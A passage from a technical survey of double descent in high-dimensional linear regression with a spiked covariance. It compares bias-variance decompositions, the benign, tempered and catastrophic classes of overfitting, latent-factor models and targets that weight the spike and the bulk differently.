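How much of the variance we attribute to the inputs and how much to the label noise depends on the order in which we average. If we average over the noise first, we attribute 0.25 to the inputs and 0.111 to the noise. If we instead fix the noise vector ε and average over the inputs first, the noise contributes nothing to the average estimate, because for Gaussian features flipping the sign of X leaves its distribution unchanged and flips the sign of X⁺ε. The average estimate is then the same for every ε, so we attribute all 0.361 of the variance to the inputs and none to the noise.

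Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, remove this ambiguity with a version of the analysis of variance, a standard statistical method for dividing variation among several causes. Each source gets the variance that remains after averaging over all the others. Each pair gets the variance the two explain together beyond what they explain separately, and so on for larger groups. Adlam and Pennington prove that this is the only division that treats the sources symmetrically and makes the variance explained by any set of sources equal the sum of the parts assigned to its subsets. In the example, the inputs alone account for 0.25, the label noise alone for 0, and their interaction for 0.111.

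*What Causes the Test Error?* (Lin and Dobriban, 2020) independently proposed the same method. It studies a two-layer linear network whose first layer is a random projection, with a ridge penalty on the second layer. Replacing the projection with the identity and letting the penalty go to zero gives minimum-norm regression without a spike. For γ above 1, the paper's formulas then give a variance of (‖β‖²/γ)(1 − 1/γ) from the inputs alone, zero from the label noise alone and σ²/(γ − 1) from the two jointly.

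Only the joint term σ²/(γ − 1) diverges at γ = 1, so the peak does not come from either source alone.

### Whether the peak is bias or variance

In the spiked model with a linear target, the bias goes to zero as γ approaches 1, whether or not we average over the inputs. The disagreement concerns models that leave out part of the signal or distort it.

Belkin and colleagues' pool of features is the simplest case. With 100 independent features with squared coefficients of 0.01 each, 40 samples and no label noise, we can run the regression on 38 of the features. The other 62 act as label noise of variance 0.62, and the expected excess risk is 0.62 · 39 ≈ 24.2. If we condition on the values of all 100 features, nothing random remains, so the whole 24.2 is bias. If we instead average the fit over the inputs before computing the bias, the 38 fitted coefficients are correct on average. The bias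 is then only the 0.62 from the omitted features, and the variance is 23.6. At the peak the expected risk is infinite, but the bias under this second definition stays near 0.6.

Bach (2024), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Double Descent for Linear Regression with Random Projections*, conditions on the inputs and the projections, and finds that both the bias and the variance diverge when the number of projections equals the number of samples. Rocks and Mehta (2020), in *Memorizing without overfitting*, average over training sets and find that only the variance diverges. They describe the earlier literature as "rife with qualitative and quantitative disagreements", which they attribute to varying definitions. In particular, they object to fixing the training inputs while drawing new test inputs, because the two then follow different distributions.

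Adlam and Pennington object for another reason. They argue that bias should measure the wrong assumptions built into a model, which ought to diminish as the model grows, but the fixed-input bias rises to a peak and then falls. They grant that the fixed-input variance conveniently vanishes when the labels have no noise.

 The two camps differ only over what to call the error that comes from unlearned signal.

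Those who attribute the peak to variance also disagree about the source of that variance. d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues (2020), in *Double Trouble in Double Descent*, study a two-layer network with a random, untrained first layer. Using a heuristic method from statistical physics, which they check against simulations, they subtract the effect of label noise first, then that of the random first layer, and then that of the inputs. In this order, the noise and the first layer account for the whole peak. Lin and Dobriban show that the attribution depends on the order. With a small fixed penalty and fewer than two input dimensions per sample, the first layer contributes the largest part of the variance if we subtract its effect before that of the inputs, but the inputs contribute the largest part if we subtract their effect first.

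The symmetric division explains the conflict. Adlam and Pennington, like Lin and Dobriban, find that only two terms diverge at the threshold as the penalty goes to zero: the joint effect of inputs and first layer, and the joint effect of inputs, first layer and label noise. Label noise therefore makes the peak worse but is not necessary for it. Lin and Dobriban write that they do not fully understand why the joint terms are so large. Based on the pool of features, the reason may be that the matrix of fitted features is nearly singular only for particular combinations of inputs and features, so changing either one usually removes the near-singularity.

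This division helps in deciding what to average over. If we average over every combination of k₁ random first layers and k₂ training sets, the joint terms shrink by a factor of k₁k₂, so either kind of averaging flattens the peak. Adlam and Pennington find that, for a fixed computing budget, redrawing the first layer is usually more efficient for narrow networks and redrawing the data for wide ones.

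A spiked covariance can produce the same kind of peak with no features missing. Suppose that K of the features are very strong spikes, that β has length 1 and lies entirely in the bulk, and that the labels have no noise. With k = K/n, the general risk formula gives

fixed-input bias = (γ − 1)/[(γ − k)(1 − k)] and averaged bias = [(γ − 1)/(γ − k)]².

With 100 samples and 1,000 features, the fixed-input bias is 1.15 with 20 spikes and 9.9 with 90, although the target does not depend on the spikes. The averaged bias is 0.84 with 20 spikes and 0.98 with 90. The difference is variation across training inputs, which arises because the fit accounts for unlearned bulk signal through spurious coefficients on the spikes. Atanasov and colleagues show a similar effect with three groups of 10, 100 and 10,000 features whose variances are 1, 0.01 and 0.00001. Their error curve has more than one descent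 even without label noise.

### Four parts instead of two

Li and Sonthalia's four parts do not depend on what we average over. They come from expanding a square. Since Σ = I + ℓuuᵀ, the excess risk for any training set is

ℓ(uᵀ(β̂ − β))² + ‖β̂‖² + ‖β‖² − 2βᵀβ̂.

They call these terms "bias", "variance", "data noise" and "target alignment", in that order. For γ above 1 and β = u, their appendix formulas reduce to

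- "bias": ℓ(1 − L)²
- "variance": L + σ²/(γ − 1)
- "data noise": 1
- "target alignment": −2L

In the example, L = 1/2 gives parts of 2.0, 0.611, 1.0 and −1.0, which add up to 2.611. The table shows how the parts change with the spike strength for γ = 10 and σ² = 1.

| ℓ | "Bias" | "Variance" | "Data noise" | "Target alignment" | Excess risk | Fixed-input bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.211 | 1 | −0.2 | 1.011 | 0.9 |
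| 8 | 2.0 | 0.611 | 1 | −1.0 | 2.611 | 2.5 |
| 80 | 0.8 | 1.011 | 1 | −1.8 | 1.011 | 0.9 |

The "bias" includes only the extra test error caused by errors along the spike. It is zero without a spike, even though the estimator then misses 90% of the coefficient. Any spike therefore raises it, including one that improves the fit. At γ = 1.5, a spike of strength 8 raises the "bias" from 0 to 0.02, while the fixed-input bias falls from 0.33 to 0.07.

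The "variance" is the squared length of the estimator times the bulk variance, which is 1 here. Most of that length can come from signal. Without label noise, this "variance" is still 0.5 in the example, whereas the fixed-input variance is zero. The "data noise" is the bulk's share of the null risk. When the target is linear in the features, the regression can learn this share, so it is not noise.

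Li and Sonthalia remark that, for a target of this kind, alignment completely cancels the variance but not the bias. The signal part of ‖β̂‖² equals βᵀβ̂ averaged over the noise, because both are the squared length of β's projection onto the row space. The alignment term is therefore minus twice the signal part, and it more than cancels that part for any β the fit partly recovers. It does not depend on the label noise, so it cancels none of the σ²/(γ − 1) that is the variance in the fixed-input split. Even under their definition of variance, the cancellation is complete only when the noise is small enough. With σ² = 10 in the example, their variance is 1.61 and the alignment term is still −1.0.

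Below γ = 1 the names fit even less well. At γ = 0.5 with the same spike, the "variance" is 2, the "data noise" is 1 and the alignment term is −2, which leaves the correct excess risk of 1. Without label noise the fit is perfect, yet the "variance" is 1. (The paper's printed "bias" for γ below 1 has a plus sign where its own lemma implies a product. Taken literally, it would add about 0.1 to the total.)

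The four-part split is useful when the target depends on the spike and the bulk with different weights, or when those weights change between training and testing. The test-time weight on the spike appears only in the "bias", and the test-time weight on the bulk appears only in the "data noise" and the alignment term, so we can track the effect of each change separately.

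## Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting as the spike grows

Theorists call an interpolating estimator benign, tempered or catastrophic according to the limit of its test error. In the spiked model, the class depends on how fast ℓ grows compared with γ and on what stays fixed as the spike grows. If ‖β‖ stays fixed, a stronger spike can make the error diverge. If the signal variance stays fixed and β lies along the spike, a stronger spike always lowers the bias.

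### The three labels

*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies overfitting by how a learning method's expected test error behaves as the number of training samples n from a distribution grows. Overfitting is benign if the error tends to that of the best possible predictor, which is σ² here. It is tempered if the error tends to a finite number above σ², and catastrophic if the error grows without limit. For example, predicting with the label of the nearest training point is tempered, and regression with exactly as many features as samples is catastrophic.

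Mallinar et al. (2022) added the tempered class because many interpolating methods seem to belong there. They trained an image-recognition network on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, with some labels flipped at random, until it fit every label. Test error rose with the number of flipped labels, and the extra error did not vanish as the training set grew. They also show that if the eigenvalues of Σ fall off as i^(−α) with α > 1, label noise adds (α − 1)σ² to the error of the minimum-norm fit. This matches the variance formula σ²S/(1 − S), because S tends to 1 − 1/α for such a spectrum.

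In the proportional limit with γ fixed above 1, every spiked model with noisy labels is tempered under these definitions, because the label noise adds a positive, finite amount, about σ²/(γ − 1), to the excess risk. Li and Sonthalia therefore take a second limit in *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression*. They first let n and d grow with d/n fixed at γ, then send γ to infinity. They call overfitting benign if the limiting excess risk is zero, tempered if it is positive and finite, and catastrophic if it is infinite.

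### How the label changes with the growth of ℓ

As γ grows, the variance σ²/(γ − 1) vanishes, leaving only the bias. The bulk part of β contributes ‖β‖² − a in the limit, and the part along the spike contributes a·g(ℓ), where g is the bias per unit of alignment. For large γ, g is close to γ²(1 + ℓ)/(γ + ℓ)². The table gives the limits that Li and Sonthalia derive with ‖β‖ fixed.

| Growth of ℓ as γ → ∞ | Limiting excess risk | Label when β = u |
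|---|---|---|
| ℓ stays bounded | ‖β‖² + ℓa | tempered |
| ℓ grows, but more slowly than γ² | infinite if a > 0 | catastrophic |
| ℓ = φγ² for a constant φ | ‖β‖² + (1/φ − 1)a | tempered |
| ℓ grows faster than γ² | ‖β‖² − a | benign |
| ℓ = d | ‖β‖² − a | benign |

As the spike gets stronger, overfitting for an aligned target thus goes from tempered to catastrophic, back to tempered and finally to benign. Benign overfitting requires β to lie entirely along u. If a tenth of ‖β‖² lies in the bulk, that tenth remains as error however strong the spike is. If β is perpendicular to u, the limit is ‖β‖² at every growth rate, and the overfitting is tempered.

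Catastrophic overfitting here is a property of a sequence of problems rather than of a single data set. At any fixed γ, the bias for β = u is at most γ/4, so it can diverge only if γ does.

The row for ℓ = d depends on the order of the two limits. If n goes to infinity first with γ fixed, d becomes infinitely larger than γ², so the bias along the spike is zero. With finite n, the bias for ℓ = d is roughly γ²/d = d/n², which is small only if d is much smaller than n². With 50 samples and 5,000 features, the limiting formula evaluated at ℓ = 5,000 gives a bias of 1.9, twice what it would be without a spike. With the same 50 samples, 50,000 features and ℓ = 50,000, it gives 19. If d grows faster than n², a spike as large as the whole bulk therefore becomes catastrophic, even though Li and Sonthalia list that case as never catastrophic.

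Label noise plays no part in the divergence, which comes from the bias, so "overfitting" is a loose name for it. Zhou and colleagues measure the cost of overfitting more directly, as the test error of the interpolating fit divided by that of the best-tuned ridge regression. They bound this ratio above by 1/(1 − S) for any true coefficients. The bound follows from the general risk formula, because a ridge penalty raises κ, which increases the shrinkage error in the numerator, while the denominator can never exceed 1. With one spike the bound tends to γ/(γ − 1), so at γ = 100 no positive penalty can lower the total error by more than about 1%, even in the catastrophic range. In Li and Sonthalia's simulations, the catastrophic range likewise persisted under every penalty they tried.

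### The error as a share of the null risk

The labels compare errors across problems of very different difficulty. With β = u and ‖β‖ = 1, the null risk is 1 + ℓ, so the signal itself becomes more variable as the spike grows. Dividing the bias by the null risk gives

γ(γ − 1)/(γ + ℓ)²,

which falls as ℓ grows, at every γ above 1. The reason is that this share equals (1 − L)² times the constant γ/(γ − 1), and the learned fraction L only increases with ℓ. Here are both measures for γ = 100.

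| ℓ | Null risk | Learned fraction L | Bias | Bias as a share of null risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 99% |
| 8 | 9 | 0.08 | 7.6 | 85% |
| 98 | 99 | 0.50 | 25 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 0.91 | 8.2 | 0.8% |
| 10,000 | 10,001 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.01% |

The estimator has almost the same error in the first and last rows, although it has learned almost nothing in the first and almost everything in the last. If we extend these rows to sequences with ℓ = 0 and ℓ = γ² respectively, both sequences have a limiting risk of 1 and both are "tempered".

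The error diverges throughout the catastrophic range, but its share of the null risk depends on how fast ℓ grows relative to γ. Here ℓ ≪ γ means that ℓ/γ tends to zero, and ℓ ≫ γ means that it tends to infinity. If ℓ grows but ℓ ≪ γ, the null risk diverges and the estimator learns nothing, so the share tends to 1. If ℓ = cγ, the share tends to 1/(1 + c)². If ℓ ≫ γ but ℓ ≪ γ², the share tends to zero, while the error diverges at the rate γ²/ℓ.

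The same change of measure reverses the finding that alignment can hurt. With ‖β‖ = 1 the share is

[(1 − 1/γ)(1 − a) + a·g(ℓ)]/(1 + ℓa),

a ratio of two linear functions of a, so it moves in one direction only as a goes from 0 to 1. It starts at 1 − 1/γ and ends at the smaller value γ(γ − 1)/(γ + ℓ)². Turning β towards a spike therefore always lowers the error as a share of the null risk, even where it raises the error itself. With 50 samples of the thousand equicorrelated features, for example, alignment raises the bias, yet the estimator explains about 98% of an aligned signal's variance.

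### The theorem on vanishing relative risk

Mahdaviyeh and Naulet proved a result of this kind in 2019 for a few growing spikes with d/n → ∞. They assume that each spiked eigenvalue λ satisfies nλ/d → ∞ (ℓ ≫ γ in the present notation) and that β has at least a fixed share of its squared length in the spiked directions. The bias divided by the null risk then goes to zero, and so does the whole excess risk if σ² and the top eigenvalue do not grow too fast.

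Their bound on the relative bias is, up to constants and terms of order 1/n,

(γ/ℓ)·(δ + γ/ℓ),

where δ is the largest share of ‖β‖² allowed in the bulk. For δ = 0 this is (γ/ℓ)², the same rate as the exact share. For δ > 0 it is pessimistic, because the theorem covers the worst β for each training set. For a β fixed before the data arrive, the limiting formula replaces the δγ/ℓ term by one of order δ/ℓ, smaller by a factor of γ.

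They left open what happens if d/(nλ) tends to a positive constant c instead of zero. They suspected a lower bound on the bias, but needed to know more about the sample eigenvectors outside the spike. For Gaussian features and β = u, the exact identity for the bias gives the limit without that information. The unlearned fraction 1 − L tends to c/(1 + c), so the bias as a share of the null risk tends to c²/(1 + c)², which is a quarter at c = 1.

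*Interpolating Predictors in High-Dimensional Factor Regression* (Bunea, Strimas-Mackey and Wegkamp, 2020) gives the opposite result for weaker spikes. If the effective rank r₀, the trace of Σ divided by its largest eigenvalue, is much larger than n, the test error of minimum-norm least squares is close to that of always predicting zero. With one spike, r₀ is (d + ℓ)/(1 + ℓ), which is much larger than n exactly when γ is large and ℓ ≪ γ. So on the relative scale there is one threshold, at ℓ of order γ, and no intermediate range of ℓ where overfitting is catastrophic.

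### Which measure to use

Both measures rank two estimators identically on the same problem, but they differ when the problem changes. Which measure to use depends on why the spike is getting stronger.

The spike can strengthen because an input varies more widely, as when a trial tests a wider range of doses. The effect of one unit of dose is unchanged, so ‖β‖ stays fixed and the response varies more. Absolute error is the relevant measure for someone who cares about errors in the units of the response. It is also the error to compare with σ² when judging whether a fit is near-optimal. At γ = 100, ℓ = 1,000 and σ² = 1, the excess risk is only 0.8% of the null risk but more than eight times the unavoidable noise. An analyst who knew u could regress on the single feature uᵀx and have an excess risk of about σ²/n. A vanishing relative risk therefore does not make overfitting benign in Mallinar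 and colleagues' sense.

The spike may strengthen because we measure more features that reflect the same underlying quantity. Adding features does not make the outcome more variable, so the signal variance a(1 + ℓ) stays fixed, ‖β‖² has to shrink roughly as 1/ℓ, and the relative error is the natural measure. If ‖β‖ were held fixed, the outcome would become more variable with each added feature.

### Conditions for benign overfitting

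Bartlett and colleagues state their conditions after rescaling the features so that the largest eigenvalue of Σ is 1. With the effective ranks r_K and R_K used earlier to bound the variance, and K the point where they split the spectrum, a sequence of covariances is benign if

r₀/n → 0, K/n → 0 and n/R_K → 0.

The last two conditions control the variance, and r₀/n controls the bias. In the spiked model, r₀/n is about γ/ℓ when ℓ is between γ and d. When ℓ ≫ γ, the split is at K = 1 and R₁ = d − 1, so n/R₁ tends to zero if γ → ∞. The covariance is then benign, even at ℓ = γ^1.5, where Li and Sonthalia find catastrophic overfitting.

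The two results do not conflict, because the rescaling changes β. Dividing every feature by √(1 + ℓ) multiplies the coefficients by √(1 + ℓ), so a bounded ‖β‖ after the rescaling amounts to a bounded null risk. The bias bound makes this explicit, since it is proportional to ‖β‖² times the largest eigenvalue of Σ:

bias ≤ constant · ‖β‖²(1 + ℓ) · √(r₀/n),

when r₀ is below n and apart from a term for the confidence level. The proof uses the fact that the projection P onto the null space of X satisfies PΣ̂P = 0. The bias is therefore βᵀP(Σ − Σ̂)Pβ, which is at most ‖β‖² times the largest singular value of Σ − Σ̂. As Mahdaviyeh and Naulet point out, this step loses a lot when a few directions dominate. As a share of the null risk it gives an error of order √(γ/ℓ), while the true share for β = u is of order (γ/ℓ)². With ‖β‖ fixed, the bound grows like √(γℓ), so it cannot detect the benign case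 at ℓ ≫ γ².

Tsigler and Bartlett give a sharper bias bound that does detect it. For a suitable split after the top K directions, and with t = Σ_{i>K} λᵢ/n, their bound is, up to a constant,

t²·Σ_{i≤K} βᵢ²/λᵢ + Σ_{i>K} λᵢβᵢ².

The second sum charges the tail for its full signal, as if the estimator learned none of it. In the first, each top coefficient contributes λᵢβᵢ² times (t/λᵢ)², which is the squared unlearned fraction when λᵢ is much larger than t. With one spike and K = 1, t is close to γ and the bound becomes

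aγ²/(1 + ℓ) + ‖β‖² − a.

In the limiting bias, g(ℓ) = (1 − 1/γ)·L²·γ²/(1 + ℓ), so the first term, aγ²/(1 + ℓ), is accurate when the learned fraction L is near 1 and γ is large. At γ = 10 and ℓ = 1,000 it gives 0.100 per unit of alignment, against a true value of 0.088, and at ℓ = 80 it gives 1.23 against 0.90. The term stays bounded only if ℓ grows at least as fast as γ², which explains the threshold in the table of growth rates.

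For weak spikes, the split at K = 1 gives a loose upper bound on the bias. At γ = 10 and ℓ = 8 the bound is 11.1, which exceeds the null risk of 9, and the true bias is 2.5. Counting the spike as part of the tail (K = 0) gives a bound equal to the null risk. For large γ, the smaller of the two bounds is at most about four times the true bias. Tsigler and Bartlett's matching lower bound on the bias holds on average when the signs of the coefficients are random.

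### Combining two sets of features

If two sets of features each have a covariance that meets the three conditions, their joint covariance meets them too. Liu and Xia (2026) prove this in *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion* for any correlation between the two sets. The trace of the joint covariance is the sum of the two traces, and its largest eigenvalue is at least as large as either block's. The joint r₀ is therefore at most the sum of the separate ones, so the condition on r₀ still holds. In the spiked model, this applies to pairs of feature sets with ℓ ≫ γ in each.

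The protection does not extend to every benign regression. Liu and Xia construct a response for which each set alone has vanishing excess risk, but the combined fit has an excess risk of at least 1/2 with probability tending to one. The first set can explain only about 1/log n of the response's variance and the second is uncorrelated with the response, so each fit is benign because there is almost nothing to learn. Together the two sets determine the response exactly, through the difference between two strongly correlated features. That difference has a variance of order 1/log n, while the implicit ridge is of order √(log n), so the interpolator hardly learns it. The coefficients needed to use the difference also grow with n, which violates the requirement that ‖β‖² times the largest eigenvalue stay bounded.

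### Latent factors

Latent-factor regression is the main case in which ℓ grows with d and the signal variance does not. As in the first section, each feature combines K hidden variables with independent unit noise. Let f be the vector of hidden variables, each with unit variance, and let the response be y = θᵀf + ξ, where ξ is noise of variance τ². If every feature has a loading vector of length 1 and the factors are equally strong, Σ has K spikes of strength ℓ = d/K. Regressing y on the features then gives a linear model with

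‖β‖² = ℓ‖θ‖²/(1 + ℓ)² and σ² = τ² + ‖θ‖²/(1 + ℓ).

The coefficients lie entirely in the spiked directions and shrink as features are added. The label noise also shrinks, towards τ², because more features determine the hidden variables more precisely.

The values in the table come from the general risk formula with 400 samples, 20 factors, ‖θ‖² = 1 and τ² = 0.1. The table reports total test error (σ² plus the excess risk) because σ² changes with d.

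| γ | Features d | Spike strength ℓ | Total test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 10 | 0.38 |
| 1.5 | 600 | 30 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 800 | 40 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 100 | 0.145 |
| 10 | 4,000 | 200 | 0.124 |
| 50 | 20,000 | 1,000 | 0.110 |

The error falls throughout γ > 1 to a limit of 0.107, far below the lowest error on the other side of the peak, which is about 0.35. Ordinary regression on the hidden variables has an error of 0.105. The limit arises because, for very large d, the independent noise in the features averages out and XXᵀ is close to (d/K)(FFᵀ + K·I), where F is the 400 × 20 matrix of hidden values. The minimum-norm fit therefore predicts like a ridge regression on the hidden variables that minimises ‖y − Ft‖² + K‖t‖².

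The ratio ℓ/γ is 20 in every row, so this sequence falls in the range where Li and Sonthalia's classification predicts catastrophic overfitting for a fixed ‖β‖. At γ = 50, a squared coefficient of 1 along the spikes would produce a bias of about 2.6. In the latent-factor model, the squared length of β is about 0.001 and the bias is 0.0026.

Bunea and colleagues bound the excess risk over τ² at finite n and d, for features and factors that need not be Gaussian. When the feature noise is roughly even across directions, their bound is, up to constants,

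‖θ‖²·γ/ℓ + (1/γ + K/n)·log n.

If each factor influences a fixed share of the features, ℓ grows like d, and the first term is of order ‖θ‖²/n. The risk then approaches τ², the best achievable with full knowledge of the factors, when γ is much larger than log n and n is much larger than both K log n and ‖θ‖². In an ordinary linear model on the same features, by contrast, the bias remains unless ‖β‖ tends to zero. The effective rank of the features alone therefore cannot distinguish the two cases.

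The bound is sufficient but not always sharp. If the features fall into K equal clusters, each driven by its own factor, ℓ is about d/K, and for ‖θ‖² of order K the bound requires n to be much larger than K². The limiting formula puts the bias at about ‖θ‖²(K/n)², which is already small when n is much larger than K^1.5. The bound still improves on Bartlett and colleagues' in this model. Bunea and colleagues give examples in which the older bound on the excess risk diverges while their own goes to zero.

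## Targets that weight the spike and the bulk differently, and changes at test time

Latent-factor regression belongs to a wider family of targets that Li and Sonthalia analyse. They split each input into a spike part and a bulk part, x = z + w with z = √ℓ·g·u, and give the two parts separate weights in the label:

y = α_Z·zᵀβ + α_A·wᵀβ + ε.

Equal weights give the linear model of the earlier sections, and α_A = 0 gives a latent-factor model with one hidden variable. The analyst observes only x, so they cannot tell how much of uᵀx came from the spike and how much from the bulk. If the weights differ, the regression error is positive below γ = 1 and peaks at γ = 1, even when the labels have no noise. Alignment helps only for a limited range of α_Z/α_A.

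### The formula and its reduction to the linear model

Write Δ = α_Z − α_A/γ. In the present notation, Li and Sonthalia's Theorem 2 gives the following limits for the expected squared error minus σ². For γ below 1 it is

σ²γ/(1 − γ) + (α_Z − α_A)²·aℓ/[(1 + ℓ)(1 − γ)],

and for γ above 1 it is

σ²/(γ − 1) + α_A²‖β‖²(1 − 1/γ) + a·[ℓ/(γ + ℓ)]·[Δ²·γ(γ² + ℓ)/((γ − 1)(γ + ℓ)) − 2α_AΔ].

We can get both lines from the well-specified formula. Rewrite the label as

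y = α_A·xᵀβ + (α_Z − α_A)·zᵀβ + ε.

Only the middle term is not linear in x. For Gaussian features, the best guess of uᵀz from x is uᵀx·ℓ/(1 + ℓ), and the error of that guess has variance ℓ/(1 + ℓ) and is independent of x. The best linear predictor therefore has coefficients

β* = α_Aβ + (α_Z − α_A)(βᵀu)·[ℓ/(1 + ℓ)]·u,

and what it leaves over, apart from ε, has variance

s² = (α_Z − α_A)²·aℓ/(1 + ℓ).

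So the problem is an ordinary linear regression with true coefficients β* and label noise variance σ² + s². The test error minus σ² equals this regression's excess risk plus s², because new labels also contain the leftover part. For γ < 1, this gives (σ² + s²)γ/(1 − γ) + s², the first line of the theorem. For γ > 1, expanding the squares in α_Z and α_A gives the second line.

When γ = ℓ = 2, α_Z = 1, α_A = 0, β = u and there is no label noise, s² and the best linear coefficient along u are both 2/3. The learned fraction is 3/4, so the bias per unit of alignment is 2 · 3/4 · 1/4 = 0.375, and the bias is 0.375 · 4/9 = 1/6. The leftover part adds s²/(γ − 1) = 2/3 as variance and another 2/3 on new labels, for a total of 1.5. The theorem gives the same total, since Δ = 1 and its expression is (2/4) · (2 · 6/4) = 1.5.

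*More Than a Toy* (2022) gives a reduction in the other direction, showing that when features outnumber samples, ridge regression on a noisy or misspecified problem behaves almost exactly like ridge regression on a noiseless problem whose true coefficient vector has a large norm. The general risk formula makes this plausible. A direction with tiny variance λᵢ and a coefficient of σ/√λᵢ adds variance σ² to the labels. The estimator learns almost none of this signal, so the signal enters the numerator of the formula as label noise would.

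### A peak without label noise

Li and Sonthalia point out that unequal weights alone can produce double descent, provided β is not perpendicular to u. In the reduction, this is the usual peak from label noise, with s² as the noise. Omitted features cause a peak in the same way in the work of Belkin and colleagues. Here the omitted information is how uᵀx splits into its two parts.

The table uses ℓ = 8, β = u, α_A = 1, α_Z = 2 and no label noise, so s² = 0.89.

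| γ | Error no predictor can remove, s² | Variance caused by s² | Bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0 | 1.78 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 8.00 | 0 | 8.89 |
| 1.1 | 0.89 | 8.89 | 0.04 | 9.82 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 2.42 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 8.92 | 9.91 |

If both weights were 1, the error would be zero in the first two rows and 2.5 in the last. The large error at γ = 10 is mostly bias, because the best linear coefficient along u has grown from 1 to 1.89 and the bias grows with its square.

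In this model s² doesn't shrink as d grows with ℓ fixed. Hastie and colleagues also plot risk curves for a misspecified model, but its approximation error decays polynomially as features are added, so extra features have a second benefit there.

### The range of weights for which alignment helps

Below γ = 1, turning β towards u can only raise the error, because s² is proportional to a and nothing offsets it. Above γ = 1, there is a trade-off, which is easiest to see with a very strong spike, ℓ = d. A unit of squared coefficient in the bulk costs α_A²(1 − 1/γ). The same unit along the spike costs no bias in the limit, since the estimator learns the spike direction fully. It does add (α_Z − α_A)² to s², which costs γ/(γ − 1) times as much once we include the variance. Alignment therefore helps when

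(α_Z − α_A)²·γ/(γ − 1) < α_A²(1 − 1/γ).

For positive weights this is |α_Z/α_A − 1| < 1 − 1/γ, or

1/γ < α_Z/α_A < 2 − 1/γ,

which is Li and Sonthalia's condition. They call the upper limit surprising, since a target that depends more on the spike might be expected to gain more from alignment. The reduction explains it: a heavier weight on the spike also increases the part of the label that x cannot predict.

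With a weaker spike the lower limit stays at 1/γ, and the upper limit becomes

1/γ + 2(γ − 1)(γ + ℓ)/[γ(γ² + ℓ)].

For γ = 10, the upper limit is 0.4 at ℓ = 8, exactly 1 at ℓ = 80, 1.75 at ℓ = 1,000 and 1.9 at ℓ = d. The value at ℓ = 80 agrees with the criterion for equal weights, ℓ > γ(γ − 2), since γ(γ − 2) = 80 when γ = 10. When ℓ = γ, the range narrows as γ grows, from 0.5–1.17 at γ = 2 to 0.05–0.23 at γ = 20.

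The lower limit doesn't depend on ℓ because the spike doesn't change the fit when α_Z = α_A/γ. An estimator trained on the bulk alone learns a fraction 1/γ of each coefficient, so its coefficient along u is about α_A(βᵀu)/γ. If the spike contributes to the labels with exactly that weight, this estimator already predicts the contribution, and the error is the same as without a spike.

Li and Sonthalia invert the ratio in one example. They state that for ℓ = γ and α_Z/α_A = 2, alignment hurts when γ is below 2 or above (9 + √57)/2 ≈ 8.27. Those limits apply to α_Z/α_A = 1/2, the ratio used in the figure they cite. When α_Z/α_A = 2 and ℓ = γ, alignment hurts at every γ.

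### What "never benign" means here

Li and Sonthalia conclude that overfitting is never benign when the weights differ. Their limit for ℓ ≫ γ², as γ grows, is

α_A²(‖β‖² − a) + (α_Z − α_A)²a.

For β parallel to u, the limiting error is (α_Z − α_A)²‖β‖², which is the limit of s². For Gaussian features no predictor of any kind can do better, so the interpolating fit is asymptotically optimal. Mallinar and colleagues' 2022 definition compares the error with that of the best possible predictor, so this case is benign under it. The paper proves that no growth rate ℓ = φγ² brings the limit to zero. This also follows from the reduction, since the error can't fall below s².

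Two targets can therefore both count as tempered and still have very different test errors. In one of their plots, with α_A = 1, α_Z = 1.1, ℓ = d and no label noise, the error at γ = 10 is about 0.011 for the aligned target and 0.9 for the perpendicular one. As γ grows, these errors tend to 0.01 and 1.

The error is still catastrophic for ℓ between a constant and γ², where the bias of an aligned target diverges much as it does with equal weights while s² stays bounded. When α_A = 0, the paper's summary table lists every growing ℓ as catastrophic, but the formula in its appendix tends to α_Z²a when ℓ ≫ γ², so the error is finite in that range.

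### New weights at test time

Suppose the training labels use weights α_Z and α_A, and the test labels use α̃_Z and α̃_A. Li and Sonthalia call this covariate shift. Statisticians usually reserve that term for a change in the input distribution with the relation between input and label held fixed, whereas here only the relation changes.

Changing the spike weight at test time adds a large error when the spike is strong. The estimator learns a coefficient of about α_Z(βᵀu) along u, so the test error contains a term of roughly ℓa(α̃_Z − α_Z)². For ℓ = d, this term diverges at every γ other than 1, including γ below 1, where the model doesn't interpolate. With ℓ = 1,000, β = u and a weight that moves from 1 to 1.1, the term is about 10. A predictor that had learned the training relation perfectly would have the same added error, so overfitting is not the cause. This error is only 0.8% of the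 variance of the test labels.

Li and Sonthalia's Theorem 3 extends the conclusion to any spike that grows with γ, as long as β is not perpendicular to u, but it needs an exception. When ℓ grows in proportion to γ, the estimator learns only a share ℓ/(γ + ℓ) of the spike's weight, and a drop in the weight at test time can match that shrinkage. For example, with γ = ℓ = 100, β = u, training weights of 1 and no label noise, the error is 25 if nothing changes at test time. If the spike's weight falls to 1/2, the error is 0.50, and it stays bounded as γ = ℓ grows. The proof is wrong in this case because it treats the bias as divergent whenever α̃_Z differs from α_Z, but the bias is the square of a sum whose two terms can cancel.

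If the spike weight stays the same, a change in the bulk weight has a bounded effect. For ℓ = d, the limit as γ grows is

α̃_A²(‖β‖² − a) + (α_Z − α̃_A)²a.

The training weight α_A does not appear in the limit, because the estimator learns almost nothing about the bulk at large γ. If β is parallel to u and α̃_A = α_Z, the error at finite γ is [σ² + (α_Z − α_A)²]/(γ − 1), which tends to zero as γ grows. Overfitting is then benign even though the training labels are misspecified, because the test labels are linear in x and the mismatch in the training labels acts as noise that the many bulk features absorb.

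The same argument works for ℓ ≫ γ², but the paper's table has "Never" in that cell. The error seems to come from the limit in the proof, which has α_A² where the preceding line has α̃_A². The table in the ICLR version corrects an error in Li and Sonthalia's October 2025 preprint. For ℓ = d and a changed spike weight, the preprint lists the catastrophic case as β perpendicular to u, but the correct condition is that β is not perpendicular to u.

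### New input covariance at test time

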